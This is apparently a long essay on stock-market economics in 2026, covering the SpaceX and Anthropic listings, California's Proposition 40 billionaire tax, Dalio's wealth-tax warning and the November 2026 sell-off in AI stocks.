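SpaceX and Anthropic sold about $205 billion of shares in their listings, including Anthropic's sale to technology companies. That is a record, but only 0.3% of a $70 trillion market. In 1929, American companies issued common stock worth about 5% of the value of all shares on the New York Stock Exchange.

Companies also take shares off the market by buying them back. S&P 500 companies spent about $1 trillion on buybacks in the year to September 2025, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices. The table compares that rate with the new supply if insiders sold every share they could, which is far more than they are likely to sell.

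| Source | Amount | Share of a $70 trillion market |
|---|---|---|
| The two listings | $205 billion | +0.3% |
| SpaceX shares released in August, at the offer price | more than $250 billion | +0.4% |
| Anthropic shares released by 2 February, at $114 | $186 billion | +0.3% |
| A year of buybacks | $1 trillion | −1.4% |

Even on that assumption, buybacks are larger than the total supply from these two companies. Without buybacks, the extra supply would lower the whole market by about 5%, assuming a multiplier of 5. Buybacks make net supply negative, and by Lamont's test of late 2025 the market as a whole still doesn't show the third sign.

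That comparison is too generous because it leaves out new shares from every other company. Many buybacks also only replace shares that companies have given to their staff. Buybacks may have slowed since 2025 as technology companies spend more on data centres, and companies tend to cut them in a crash, just when buyers are needed.

Supply matters more within AI stocks. If those are worth around $25 trillion, the two listings added 0.8% to the total. Internet companies sold about 4% of their sector's value in the thirteen months to April 2000. Including all the shares released from lock-ups raises the AI figure to about 2.6%, which would lower prices by 3% to 13%, depending on the multiplier. OpenAI could add another $105 billion or so of shares in 2027 if it were worth $1.25 trillion and sold the same fraction of itself as Anthropic did.

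The releases could grow too. Anthropic's lock-ups cover about 15.5 billion shares, including some that it has not yet issued. At $114 each, they are worth almost $1.8 trillion, more than a year of buybacks. Shareholders would sell most of them within a year only if they very strongly wanted or needed cash.

The effect on the market also depends on what sellers do with the money. An employee who sells Anthropic shares and puts the proceeds into an index fund lowers the price of one stock and slightly raises the price of hundreds of others. The sale takes money out of the stock market only if the proceeds go elsewhere, such as to a house, a tax bill or a savings account. When index funds buy Anthropic, they must sell a little of everything else to pay for it, so their purchases support Anthropic's share price but not the market as a whole.

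### What listings do for buyers, staff and the companies

Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (2026) reported that, before Anthropic filed for its listing, some analysts doubted investors would want two big AI listings at once. But there was enough demand for Anthropic to set its price above the range it had first proposed, and the underwriters took all the extra shares on offer. A listing adds to the supply of shares, but it also opens them to pension funds, index funds and ordinary savers, many of whom couldn't buy them while the company was private.

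A public listing also makes a rush for cash less likely. Staff at a private company may wait years for a chance to sell shares and then sell as many as they can, because they don't know when the next chance will come. On an exchange they can sell a few each month, and most will want to, since their salaries and savings both depend on the same company.

Anthropic will spend much of its cash on computing power from chipmakers and cloud companies. Several of its suppliers are among the seven technology companies that bought $26 billion of its shares, so some of their money will come back to them as sales. This spending supports the profits behind other AI stocks as long as investors keep buying new shares. If investors stopped, Anthropic and its rivals might have to order less, which would reduce their suppliers' profits.

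Anthropic is in a much stronger position than the internet companies that ran out of money in 2000, and it is unlikely to need to sell shares in a hurry. Fortune put its revenue in May at an annual rate of $47 billion, so the $117.6 billion it raised in November equals two and a half years of revenue at that rate.

The founders' fortunes are still almost entirely on paper. Anthropic's seven co-founders plan to give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). A charity would have to sell shares to pay for vaccines. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, so if foundations received all of this stock and sold only enough to meet that rule, they would sell about $5.6 billion a year. That would be about 0.4% of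 Anthropic's value at the offer price, and they could spread the sales over the year.

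## California's proposed billionaire tax and the selling it could force

A tax has a due date, so it gives shareholders less choice about when to sell than giving shares away does. In November 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' net worth (everything they own minus their debts). A year earlier, Roytburg had linked the plan to Dalio's warning, as the kind of political shock that could force owners to sell on a huge scale.

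### Who would have paid, and on what

The tax would cover people who lived in California on 1 January 2026, so nobody could avoid it by leaving during the campaign. It would apply to their wealth on 31 December 2026. The full rules, in the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, exclude most pensions and any land and houses that people own directly, and treat a married couple as one person. The rate would rise in steps from zero at $1 billion to 5% at $1.1 billion, so someone with $1.05 billion would owe 2.5%, or about $26 million.

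The measure's backers counted around 200 billionaires in California, with $2 trillion between them, while the California Budget & Policy Center puts the number of billionaires at roughly 250. A 5 percent tax on $2 trillion would raise $100 billion, the sum that supporters promised. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the state's nonpartisan budget adviser, was more cautious. Its *Proposition 40* (2026) estimated "tens of billions of dollars" because share prices change and billionaires would look for ways to pay less.

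Listed shares were simple to value because the proposal used their market price on 31 December. It ruled out using the price that a forced sale would produce. The tax would therefore fall on wealth in Dalio's sense.

The tax would generally value a private company by adding its book value (its assets minus its debts, according to its accounts) to 7.5 times its average yearly profit. A company with a book value of $1 billion and average yearly profits of $200 million would be valued at $2.5 billion. But if investors had bought shares at a $10 billion valuation within two years of the valuation date, the tax would normally use $10 billion.

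That rule could be harsh on founders. Gornall and Strebulaev estimated that headline valuations overstated the value of ordinary shares by 56% on average. For a founder whose shares were overstated by that much, a 5% tax on the headline figure would take about 7.8% of what the shares were worth.

Another rule presumed that an owner's share of a private company was at least as large as her share of the votes. A founder with 10% of the shares and 60% of the votes would by default owe tax on 60% of the company, and the tax would equal 30% of the value of her actual stake. She could submit an independent appraisal instead, but only with "clear and convincing evidence" that the presumption was badly wrong.

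### Paying over five years, or later

Owners could pay the whole tax in spring 2027 along with their 2026 income tax, or pay it in five equal yearly instalments with a charge of 7.5% a year on the unpaid balance. A founder worth $10 billion would owe $500 million, or $100 million a year for five years plus a total of $75 million in charges. A bank loan at 6% would be cheaper, but the bank could make a margin call if her shares fell.

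The measure also let some owners delay payment until they had cash. An owner qualified if she owed more tax than all her listed shares and other traded assets were worth. Suppose the same founder has $100 million of listed shares and the other $8 billion of her fortune in a private company. She would pay about $100 million at first. The state would collect 5% of whatever she later took out of the company, perhaps when she sold it. If the company failed, she would owe little more.

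This would have prevented much of the forced selling that Dalio fears, but a founder whose company had just listed would not have qualified, because her shares counted as traded assets even if a lock-up stopped her from selling them. She would have had to borrow or pay in instalments.

The tax owed also would not shrink if prices fell after 31 December. If the founder's $10 billion lost 78% of its value, as the Nasdaq did after March 2000, her $500 million tax would equal 23% of what she had left. Technology workers who exercised stock options in 2000 had the same problem.

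### The vote

California's secretary of state, Shirley Weber, announced on 17 June 2026 that the measure had enough signatures to go on the ballot, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Billionaire Tax Moves Closer to November Ballot* (2026). That month, the health workers' union behind it offered to lower the rate to 2%, but Governor Gavin Newsom's office still thought the tax was fundamentally flawed.

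On 3 November, 52% of voters rejected the proposed tax, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback despite big wins* (2026). Opponents had outspent supporters by ten to one. One committee against the tax raised more than $333 million, including large donations from Google co-founder Sergey Brin.

Voters also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on the ownership of anything except real estate. According to the official summary in the California Secretary of State's *Prop 42*, the measure cancels any conflicting tax enacted after 1 January 2026, so it might have blocked Proposition 40 even if both had passed. LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026) reported that the union plans to try again in 2028. It would now also have to persuade voters to undo the ban.

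Lawyers had expected a long legal fight over the tax. The California Tax Foundation's *Proposition 40 White Paper Describes Wealth Tax Measure’s Drafting Errors, Implementation Challenges* (2026) called its valuation and residency rules "constitutionally unsound". Once the measure was defeated, there was no tax to challenge. Some billionaires had already reduced their ties to California. Around the residency deadline, the press reported that Google's other founder, Larry Page, had bought houses in Miami and that the investor Peter Thiel had opened an office there. Nobody has a reliable count of how many people left because of the tax.

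The tax never took effect, so no one had to sell shares to pay it. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq 100 had reached record highs four weeks before the vote, so the prospect of the tax does not seem to have frightened investors much. That is weak evidence, though, because polls had given opponents some confidence that the tax would fail.

### Dalio's sum for the whole country

Dalio worries more about a national wealth tax. By his figures, as reported by Business Today, American households own about $150 trillion but have less than $5 trillion in cash, and a yearly tax of 1% to 2% would require $1 trillion to $2 trillion in cash. He thinks almost all of it would have to come from selling assets. He expects the sales to burst the bubble, raise borrowing costs and drive capital abroad.

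His multiplication is slightly off, since 1% to 2% of $150 trillion is $1.5 trillion to $3 trillion. His figure for wealth is also low. The Federal Reserve put household net worth at about $176 trillion in mid-2025 and $195.9 trillion a year later. On the later figure, the tax would come to about $2 trillion to $3.9 trillion, so the corrections make his case look stronger.

The argument looks weaker once the cash figure is corrected. Dalio's figure of just under $5 trillion roughly matches what the Federal Reserve's Financial Accounts for 2025 show for notes, coins and current accounts alone. Households had about $10 trillion more in savings accounts and fixed-term deposits, and about $5 trillion in money market funds. Most people could turn these into spendable money within days, sometimes after paying a small penalty. Including them brings the total to nearly $20 trillion, four times Dalio's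 figure.

Even with the right number, comparing a year's tax with the amount of cash is misleading. The federal government already collects about $5 trillion a year (Fortune, 2026), more than all the cash in Dalio's calculation. Households don't run out of cash because the government spends the money and they earn it again.

Dalio also concedes that a wealth tax would fall only on the rich. In Wallstreetcn's translation of the essay, he discusses taxing the top 1% to 10%, but serious proposals are narrower. According to EconoFact, one bill in Congress would tax net assets above $1 billion at 5% but lacks the support to pass.

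The richest 0.1% of households own roughly $25 trillion. A 1% tax on that wealth would raise about $250 billion a year, a sixth of what Dalio's calculation implies. These households could pay much of it from income, since their $16 trillion of shares and mutual funds probably brings in about $180 billion a year in dividends before tax. Founders of AI companies are an exception because they receive little or nothing in dividends.

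### How much selling these taxes could cause

The table assumes that everyone who owes the tax pays all of it by selling shares. The last column uses Gabaix and Koijen's price multiplier of 5.

| Tax | Paid per year | Share of a $70 trillion market | Fall in share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% on all households, with Dalio's $150 trillion | $3 trillion | 4.3% | 21% |
| 1% on all households, with Dalio's $150 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 2.1% | 11% |
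| 2% on the richest 0.1% | $500 billion | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| 1% on the richest 0.1% | $250 billion | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| California's tax, paid at once | $100 billion | 0.14% | 0.7% |
| California's tax, one of five instalments | $20 billion | 0.03% | 0.1% |

A 2% wealth tax on every household could cause a bear market, but nobody proposes taxing ordinary workers' savings this way. An annual 2% tax on only the richest 0.1% could still leave stock prices about 17% lower after five years than they would have been without it. That effect would build gradually, whereas Dalio describes a sudden rush for cash.

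California's tax would have been too small to burst a bubble. However, the estimate leaves out the tax people would owe on selling their shares. A founder whose shares cost her almost nothing would owe federal tax of 23.8% and California tax of up to 13.3% on the sale, so she would have to sell about $159 of shares to keep $100. If everyone were in her position, they would sell $159 billion of shares, and prices would fall by 1.1%. With the highest estimated multiplier, 20, prices would fall by about 4.5%, less than half of the 10% drop that counts as a correction.

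Instalments would have cut each year's sales to about a fifth. The 7.5% charge would have raised total sales slightly, but sellers would have had more time to find buyers at a good price, and some owners could have paid each instalment out of that year's income.

The effect on AI stocks might have been larger, because many of California's billionaires made their money in technology. If all $159 billion of sales had been in AI stocks, they would have equaled 0.6% of the sector's value and lowered its prices by 0.6% to 3%, depending on the multiplier.

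A single founder's sales would not have overwhelmed the market either. The California Secretary of State's *Argument in Favor of Proposition 40* put Brin's fortune at nearly $300 billion, which implies a tax of about $15 billion. If he had paid by selling shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, and owed the full tax on his gains, he would have needed to sell about $24 billion worth. That is roughly 0.6% of a company worth more than $4 trillion, and investors trade a similar amount of its stock in a few days.

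### Where the tax money would have gone

Buyers such as pension funds, index funds and ordinary savers would have bought the shares, and the billionaires would have used the cash to pay the state. Proposition 40 reserved 90% of the money for health care and the rest for education and food assistance. The state could spend up to $25 billion of it a year.

Hospitals and nurses spend most of what they receive, so little of that spending would have returned to the stock market, and the sales would have been a net outflow from shares. If the state had collected $100 billion in 2027, it would have needed at least four years to spend it. It would probably have kept the unspent money in bank deposits and short-term bonds.

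### How owners pay wealth taxes in Norway

Norway taxes wealth at about 1% a year, including the wealth of many people who are far from billionaires. The economists Janis Berzins, Øyvind Bøhren and Bogdan Stacescu studied private Norwegian companies whose main owners had little cash compared with their wealth tax. These owners took more money out of their companies in dividends and salaries. The companies had less cash left and grew more slowly.

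This supports Dalio's claim that a wealth tax creates a need for cash, but the owners mostly raised it without selling their companies. They also owed tax on the dividends they took out to pay the wealth tax, much as a Californian would owe tax when selling shares to pay it. Norway's top tax on dividends is nearly 38%, so an owner has to take out about 1.6 kroner in dividends to pay 1 krone of wealth tax.

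But another Norwegian study, by Marie Bjørneby, Simen Markussen and Knut Røed, found that private companies hired more people when their owners owed more wealth tax. Norway assigns private companies low values for tax purposes, so owners can cut their tax bills by moving savings from the bank into the business. California's tax would have offered start-ups little of this advantage, because it would normally have used the valuation from a recent funding round.

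The rich seem more likely to leave over a wealth tax when moving is easy. A study of Sweden and Denmark led by Katrine Jakobsen found that raising the top wealth tax rate by one percentage point reduced the number of wealthy taxpayers by only about 2% in the long run. In Switzerland, where each canton sets its own rate, Marius Brülhart and colleagues found that reported wealth rose by 43% within six years of a one-percentage-point cut, with about a quarter of the rise coming from people moving. California is probably more like a Swiss canton, since moving to Nevada is much easier than moving abroad.

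### The arguments for and against

The best argument for the tax is that billionaires who keep their shares until they die never pay income tax on the gains. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Is Taxing Wealth Possible?* calls this the main reason the tax system becomes more lenient at the very top. Supporters also pointed out that the wealth of California's billionaires grew from $700 billion in 2019 to over $2 trillion in 2025. Billionaires' fortunes have grown by an average of 7% a year since the 1980s. At that rate, $2 trillion would grow by $140 billion in a year, which is more than the whole tax.

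Supporters wanted the tax to make up for federal cuts, which they expected to cost California's health insurance programme for poor people up to $19 billion a year. Opponents replied that a one-time tax can't pay for a permanent need.

They also argued that the tax would lose money overall. The Hoover Institution's *CA Decides* estimates a net loss of $25 billion, because departing billionaires would stop paying California income tax. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the state to lose less than $1 billion a year in income tax. At a 3% discount rate, losing $1 billion every year forever is equivalent to losing about $33 billion today. With that loss, California would end up $25 billion worse off only if the wealth tax raised less than $8 billion, and the office expected it to raise tens of billions. The Hoover figure therefore requires either much larger income tax losses or much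 less wealth tax revenue than the office expected.

Opponents had a stronger argument about what might come next. A state that has taxed wealth once, using a residency date ten months before the vote, could do it again. Billionaires could not have escaped the first tax by leaving in 2027, but they might have left to avoid a second. California could then lose new companies as well as income tax, and nobody can estimate that loss with much confidence.

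### Dalio's alternative

Dalio opposed wealth taxes before the AI boom. In 2021 he said that a proposed wealth tax "crosses the line and is unnecessary," according to Advisor Perspectives (2021). The plan would have taxed wealth above $50 million at 2% a year and wealth above $1 billion at 3%. Advisor Perspectives calculated that it would cost him $598 million in the first year and halve his fortune in 23 years. The 23-year figure is right only if his investments earn nothing. If they grew by 7% a year before the tax, his fortune would more than double in that time.

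He would prefer a modest tax on unrealised gains. This would spare an owner whose shares had not risen, but it would also require cash from people who have sold nothing. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Arguments Against Taxing Unrealized Capital Gains of Very Wealthy Fall Flat* explains that critics made that objection to President Biden's plan for households with more than $100 million. The plan's minimum rate was 25%, according to the Cato Institute.

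In a boom, even a modest tax on unrealized gains could require as much cash as a wealth tax. If shares rise by 20% in a year, a 10% tax on the gain takes 2% of their original value. The S&P 500 rose by almost 20% in the eleven months after Dalio's essay. The first bill could be much bigger if the tax also covered gains from earlier years. Households worth at least $100 million had $8.5 trillion in unrealized gains in 2022, according to Progressive Charlestown's *$8.5 Trillion in Untaxed Assets* (2024). A 10% tax on all of those gains would be $850 billion, more than eight times what supporters of California's tax hoped to raise.

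A tax on gains would also require the most cash after the best years for shares, and it might come due after prices had fallen. An investor who owed such a tax on gains from 1999 would have had to pay it in April 2000, when the Nasdaq was already a third below its peak.

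## The fall in AI stocks in November 2026

Californians rejected the billionaire tax on the day of the national midterm elections. Two days later, the S&P 500 had its worst day since April 2025, and by 20 November falling AI stocks had pulled it into its first correction in more than a year and a half.

### From the October record to early December

The S&P 500 set its record on 6 October. On 19 November it closed at 7,175.83, 8.2% below that record, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026). These figures imply a record of about 7,817.

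Americans voted on 3 November, and the Dow rose 3% the next day, its best performance after a midterm election since 1982. On 5 November, the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, and the Nasdaq 100, which tracks the exchange's largest companies outside finance, fell 6.4%.

Shares recovered part of that loss over the following week, then fell again. The S&P 500 lost 8.6% and the Nasdaq Composite 10% between the close on 13 November (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close mixed*, 2026) and the close on 20 November. More than a third of the week's losses came on Friday, 20 November. AMD fell 13.3% that day and Nvidia 13.8% (Troise and Veiga, *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, 2026).

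Prices jumped on Monday 23 November, when Nvidia unexpectedly brought back Jensen Huang, who had recently resigned as chief executive. They swung for the rest of the week, but the S&P 500 finished it 5.6% higher. AI stocks fell again on 4 December.

| Date | S&P 500 close | Change that day | Below its record | Nasdaq Composite close | Change that day | Below its record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
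| 5 November | 7,354 | −4.4% | 6% | 24,315 | −5.5% | 12% |
| 13 November | 7,562 | −0.4% | 3% | 25,136 | −0.9% | 9% |
| 20 November | 6,910 | −3.7% | 12% | 22,618 | −5.3% | 18% |
| 25 November | 7,183 | −0.3% | 8% | 23,586 | −0.6% | 15% |
| 27 November | 7,297 | +1.6% | 7% | 24,130 | +2.3% | 13% |
| 4 December | 7,297 | −1.5% | 7% | 24,187 | −2.4% | 12% |

At one point during trading on 25 November, the Nasdaq 100 was down 4.7% for the day and 20% from its October record, according to Bloomberg figures in 凤凰网's *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026). Many news outlets reported in headlines that it was close to a bear market. The S&P 500 was down 3.2% at its worst that day but only 0.3% at the close, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). The Nasdaq 100 presumably recovered too and closed well short of a 20% fall from its record.

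Bloomberg put the loss of market value at more than $8.5 trillion, which looks slightly high. Stanciuc gives a loss of $2.3 trillion for the 6.4% fall on 5 November, which implies that a 20% fall from the record would be worth nearer $7.7 trillion. About $8 trillion is a reasonable estimate of the loss at its largest.

### Limits on data centres

The most common explanation for the fall on 5 November was the election. Democrats had won, and so had several candidates who wanted to slow data centre construction. CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026) linked the drop to what those wins might mean for AI companies.

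A limit on data centres hurts the companies that sell equipment for them more than the companies that pay for them, which at least keep their money. Share prices fit this quite well. On 5 November, AMD fell 17.3%, Nvidia 9.3% and GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, 7.5%. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet, which pay for much of the building, fell between 2% and 4%.

The timing fits less well, because investors knew most of the results on 4 November, when shares rose strongly. They may have needed a day to look past the national result to the local races, but it is easy to come up with such an explanation afterwards.

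### The trouble at Nvidia

Some of the fall had to do with Nvidia. American officials and senators were looking into how some of its most advanced chips had ended up in China, and the scandal led to Huang's resignation. By 20 November, Nvidia's shares had fallen more than 25% since the scandal broke. Investors also wondered what a new chief executive would do about the billions of dollars that Nvidia had invested in other AI companies or guaranteed on their behalf.

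Nvidia accounted for about 23% of the Nasdaq 100's 20% fall from its record, or between four and five percentage points. The scandal didn't cause all of that, since other chipmakers also fell heavily. But when Huang came back, Nvidia's shares rose 31% in a day. Its shareholders can't have needed much less cash on Monday than on Friday, so most of that rise must have come from a change of opinion. Traders who had bet against Nvidia may have added to it by rushing to buy the shares back.

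The shares fell 7.8% on 4 December, a day after senators questioned Huang and amid a report that Nvidia would miss its deadline for filing quarterly accounts.

### Interest rates

Higher interest rates are the main trigger in Dalio's argument, and investors expected them. The Federal Reserve kept its main rate between 3.75% and 4% in late October, but the minutes of that meeting showed that nearly all its officials expected to raise it in December. The minutes came out on 18 November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026). On the same day, Fed governor Christopher Waller said that a half-point rise was probably needed.

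The next day more than 90% of the companies in the S&P 500 fell, and the Dow, which has fewer technology companies, lost about as much as the Nasdaq Composite. Such a broad fall is consistent with a threat of higher interest rates, which affects nearly every share.

On the worst days, though, long-term interest rates fell. The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds went from 4.90% to 4.84% on 5 November, from 5.04% to 4.93% on 20 November and from 5.08% to 5.02% on 4 December. It did rise by 0.2 percentage points between 5 and 19 November, but if investors wanted a return of 5.2% instead of 5%, even a share that paid nothing for ten years would lose only about 2% of its price. Rates may have made investors nervous, but they explain little of a 10% fall in one week.

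### Doubts about demand and borrowed money

Spending on AI had also turned the cash flow of Alphabet, Meta and Amazon negative by the third quarter, according to the Bloomberg report. These companies can borrow easily, but they can't pay for data centres out of their own profits while their cash flow is negative.

Michael Antonelli, a strategist at the investment bank Baird, told Troise and Veiga that investors were giving up the idea that AI companies could "continue to spend unlimited amounts of money". But he did not think the long rise in shares since October 2022 was over.

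Firmer evidence about demand came in early December, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) adds that this rate of revenue was roughly the same as two months earlier and followed a muted response to OpenAI's latest model.

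OpenAI's revenue matters to companies that have borrowed to serve it. In September 2025 the Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from the software company Oracle over about five years. That averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's total revenue in November 2026. Oracle needs to build the data centres before it gets most of the money. In February 2026 it announced plans to raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year by borrowing and selling new shares.

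On 4 December Oracle's shares fell to their lowest level in more than three years. CoreWeave's lost 12%, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). CoreWeave rents out computing power and has borrowed billions of dollars against its chips and its customers' contracts.

Oracle and CoreWeave have to pay interest and repay loans by fixed dates, and Dalio might point to these debts as the need for cash he has in mind. But the sellers were shareholders, who don't owe the companies' debts. They sold because they thought the companies might not make enough profit to repay their loans. Debt makes that doubt more serious, since a company with large loans can fail after a disappointment that a company without them would survive.

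### Anthropic's listing

The supply of new shares is a weaker explanation. Anthropic's listing came two weeks after the first big fall, and the $93.5 billion public offering was about 0.4% of the value of AI stocks.

It did, however, create a deadline. Buyers in a listing usually have to pay within a day or two, so investors had to find $93.5 billion at about the time of the two worst days of that week, 19 and 20 November. If they raised it all by selling other AI stocks, those stocks would fall by 0.4% to 1.9%, assuming a price multiplier between 1 and 5. Some will have used cash or sold other assets. Investors had also hoped that the listing would bring new buyers to AI stocks in general, and the shares' weak second day disappointed them.

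### How leveraged funds have to trade

Leveraged funds had to sell, whatever their managers thought of AI. Each fund promises a fixed multiple of the market's daily return, so it has to adjust its holdings every day.

Suppose a fund has $10 billion of its investors' money and promises twice the daily return of an index. It needs $20 billion of exposure to the index, half of which it gets by borrowing or through contracts with banks. If the index falls 5%, the exposure shrinks to $19 billion and the fund loses $1 billion, leaving its investors with $9 billion. The fund now needs only $18 billion of exposure, so it must sell $1 billion.

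The general rule follows from the same steps. Call the fund's assets A, its multiple L and the day's return r. After the day's move, the fund has exposure of L × A × (1 + r). Its assets are now A × (1 + L × r), so it needs exposure of L × A × (1 + L × r). The difference between the two is what it has to trade:

amount to trade = L × (L − 1) × r × A

A negative result means the fund has to sell. With L = 3, a $10 billion fund would have to sell $3 billion after a 5% fall, three times as much as with L = 2.

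Funds that bet against the market also add to the selling when the market falls. For a fund that promises the opposite of the index's return, L is −1, so L × (L − 1) is 2, the same as for a fund that doubles the return. After a 5% fall, the inverse fund has gained money and has to enlarge its bet by selling more.

The effect is strongest in funds tied to a single volatile share. When Nvidia fell 13.8% on 20 November, a $5 billion fund that doubles its daily return would have shrunk to $3.6 billion and had to sell about $1.4 billion of Nvidia exposure. When the shares rose 31% the following Monday, the fund would have had to buy about $2.2 billion.

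This selling meets the definition of forced selling exactly, but it is small relative to the whole market. The Nasdaq 100's companies were worth about $36 trillion before the fall of 5 November. With a multiplier of 5, lowering that value by 6.4% would take about $460 billion of net selling. To sell that much in response to such a fall, leveraged funds with a multiple of 3 would need assets of $1.2 trillion, and funds with a multiple of 2 would need $3.6 trillion. Leveraged funds have never held close to either amount.

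These funds also can't start a fall, because they sell only after prices have moved. They could hardly have worsened the fall on 25 November either. Most of them trade near the close, based on the whole day's return, and by then the Nasdaq 100 had probably recovered most of its 4.7% loss, so they would have had very little to sell.

### Funds that sell when markets become erratic

Some other funds hold fewer shares when prices swing more. For example, a fund that aims to keep the monthly variation in its value steady halves its holdings if it expects the market's swings to double.

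The VIX, an index of how much volatility investors expect in the S&P 500, rose more than 65% on 5 November, from below 17 to 27.45. A fund that set its shareholdings strictly by the VIX would have sold about 40% of its shares. Most such funds use the actual price changes of the past few weeks instead, so they react more slowly, and their sales would have been spread over much of November.

Andrew Slimmon of Morgan Stanley Investment Management probably had investors like these in mind, along with hedge funds, when he said on 27 November that "so much fast money has delevered out of tech". To delever is to sell holdings and pay off debt. His remark, in Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026), is the most direct testimony that borrowed money left AI stocks. But he gave no figures, and he did not say whether lenders had demanded repayment or the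 funds had chosen to take less risk. He expected that the same investors would have to buy back in if prices kept rising.

### Margin loans

FINRA, the brokers' regulator, publishes total American margin debt about three weeks after each month ends, so November's figure is not due until late December. Margin debt was $1.2 trillion when Dalio wrote his essay. If it kept pace with share prices, it reached about $1.4 trillion when they hit their record in October.

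Brokers' loans shrank by 28% in October 1929. If American margin debt shrank by the same proportion in November 2026, and borrowers raised all the money by selling shares, they would have sold about $400 billion, or 0.6% of the market. With a multiplier of 5, that would lower share prices by about 3%. So even repayment on the scale of 1929 would explain only about a quarter of the S&P 500's fall from its record to its lowest close.

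Most borrowers with a mixture of shares were probably in no danger. Someone who bought $100 of an S&P 500 fund at the peak with $50 of borrowed money had about $88 of shares on 20 November and still owed $50. Her own stake was 43% of the value, well above the minimum of 25%.

Owners of a few AI stocks had much less room before a margin call. AMD's falls on 5 and 20 November alone would have cut $100 of its shares to about $72. A buyer who had borrowed $50 of the $100 would have been left with a stake of about 30%, just above the minimum. Many brokers require more than the minimum for such volatile shares, and a customer of one of those brokers would probably have got a margin call.

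FINRA's total also leaves out some kinds of borrowing, including contracts with banks that give a hedge fund exposure to shares it doesn't own. If a large fund was in trouble in November, the total might not show it.

### What else fell and what recovered

If investors had been rushing to raise cash, the prices of assets unrelated to AI should also have fallen, but most shares outside technology rose on 20 November, when the S&P 500 fell 3.7%. The food company General Mills gained 3.7% and the homebuilder Lennar 1%. On 4 December, too, more shares in the index rose than fell.

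Treasury bonds are an even better test, because they are the easiest asset to sell. When investors rushed to raise cash in March 2020, they sold Treasuries as well as shares, and for some days yields rose as shares collapsed. In November 2026 investors bought Treasuries on the worst days, which pushed yields down, so they seem to have wanted safety more than cash.

Investors' need for money also does not easily explain the pattern of falls among technology shares. Microsoft and Alphabet shares are among the easiest in the world to sell in large amounts, so an owner who had to raise $1 billion by the evening would probably have sold them first. Yet they fell much less than AMD on 5 November.

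Gold is a partial exception. Reuters mentions that precious metals fell sharply in a few sessions before recovering on 27 November, and investors who need cash often sell gold. But gold pays no interest, so its price also tends to fall when people expect interest rates to rise, and people expected a rise that month.

None of this rules out forced selling by investors who owned only chip stocks. A hedge fund that had borrowed heavily to bet on AMD and Micron would have no other stocks, such as General Mills, to sell. Forced selling would also help explain why prices fell so fast and rebounded so sharply.

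By 4 December the S&P 500 had regained about 43% of its losses and the Nasdaq Composite just under a third. This rebound would fit forced selling. Jamie Cox of Harris Financial Group told Reuters that the market was so oversold that "a bounce was inevitable". But news explains the price changes at least as well as the end of forced sales does, since the biggest gains came on the day Huang returned and the losses resumed when investors read about OpenAI's revenue.

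Nobody yet knows who all the buyers were. Bargain hunters clearly bought on several days, and index funds had to buy Anthropic. Large American fund managers do not have to report their end-of-December holdings until mid-February 2027, and those reports will show only the change over the whole quarter. The broad prices at which shares traded are public, but it is not known whether the sellers had a choice.

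### Doubts about profits

This case is evidence against Dalio's claim that bubbles don't burst because people suddenly decide profits will be too low. The clearest example is SoftBank, whose shares in Tokyo were up 15% early on 4 December but finished the day down 7% after the Journal's report on OpenAI's revenue. SoftBank's debts and its shareholders' bills hadn't changed since the morning, but investors had learned that OpenAI, its biggest investment, was selling less than planned.

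Good news about profits also moved prices, even on the worst days. The advertising company AppLovin rose 31% on 5 November after it reported better results than analysts had expected.

But profits were still growing. Nvidia reported on 17 November that its quarterly revenue had risen 103% in a year to $115.8 billion, while analysts had forecast about $109 billion. It expected $130 billion in the next quarter, which was also above analysts' forecasts. The shares rose at first, gave up the gain the next day and fell 13.8% two days after that. Judging by profit forecasts alone, one could conclude that Dalio was right and that something other than profits must have brought the shares down.

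Peter Berezin thinks AI may be an earnings bubble, in which profits are real but temporary. If so, good results from Nvidia don't rule out a bubble.

This can happen because of accounting rules. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 of chips and the chipmaker earns a profit of $60 on them. The chipmaker counts the $60 at once. The cloud company expects to use the chips for five years, so it counts $20 of the cost each year. In the first year the two companies' combined profits rise by $40, even if no customer has paid for any AI. If the cloud company buys no chips the following year, the chipmaker earns nothing from it, but the cloud company still counts $20 of the old cost, leaving a combined loss of $20.

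The third-quarter results look much like the first year in that example. The same spending doubled Nvidia's revenue and turned cash flow negative at several of its largest customers. That spending can continue if people pay enough for AI services, and OpenAI's revenue in November was a reason to doubt that they soon would.

Berezin's view therefore explains more of the November fall than Dalio's does. It accounts for falling prices at companies with record profits, the larger losses among suppliers, and the reaction to OpenAI's revenue. It doesn't explain the scandal at Nvidia, or why investors became worried in November when much of the spending had been public for a year.

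The two views may also be closer than they sound. AI builders need new money from lenders and shareholders, who decide how much to provide based on what they expect the builders to earn. If doubts about profits end that funding and the builders then cut their orders, both men would be partly right. That had not happened by early December. Anthropic had just raised more than $100 billion, and Nvidia expected its sales to keep growing.

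### Dalio's warning and the October record

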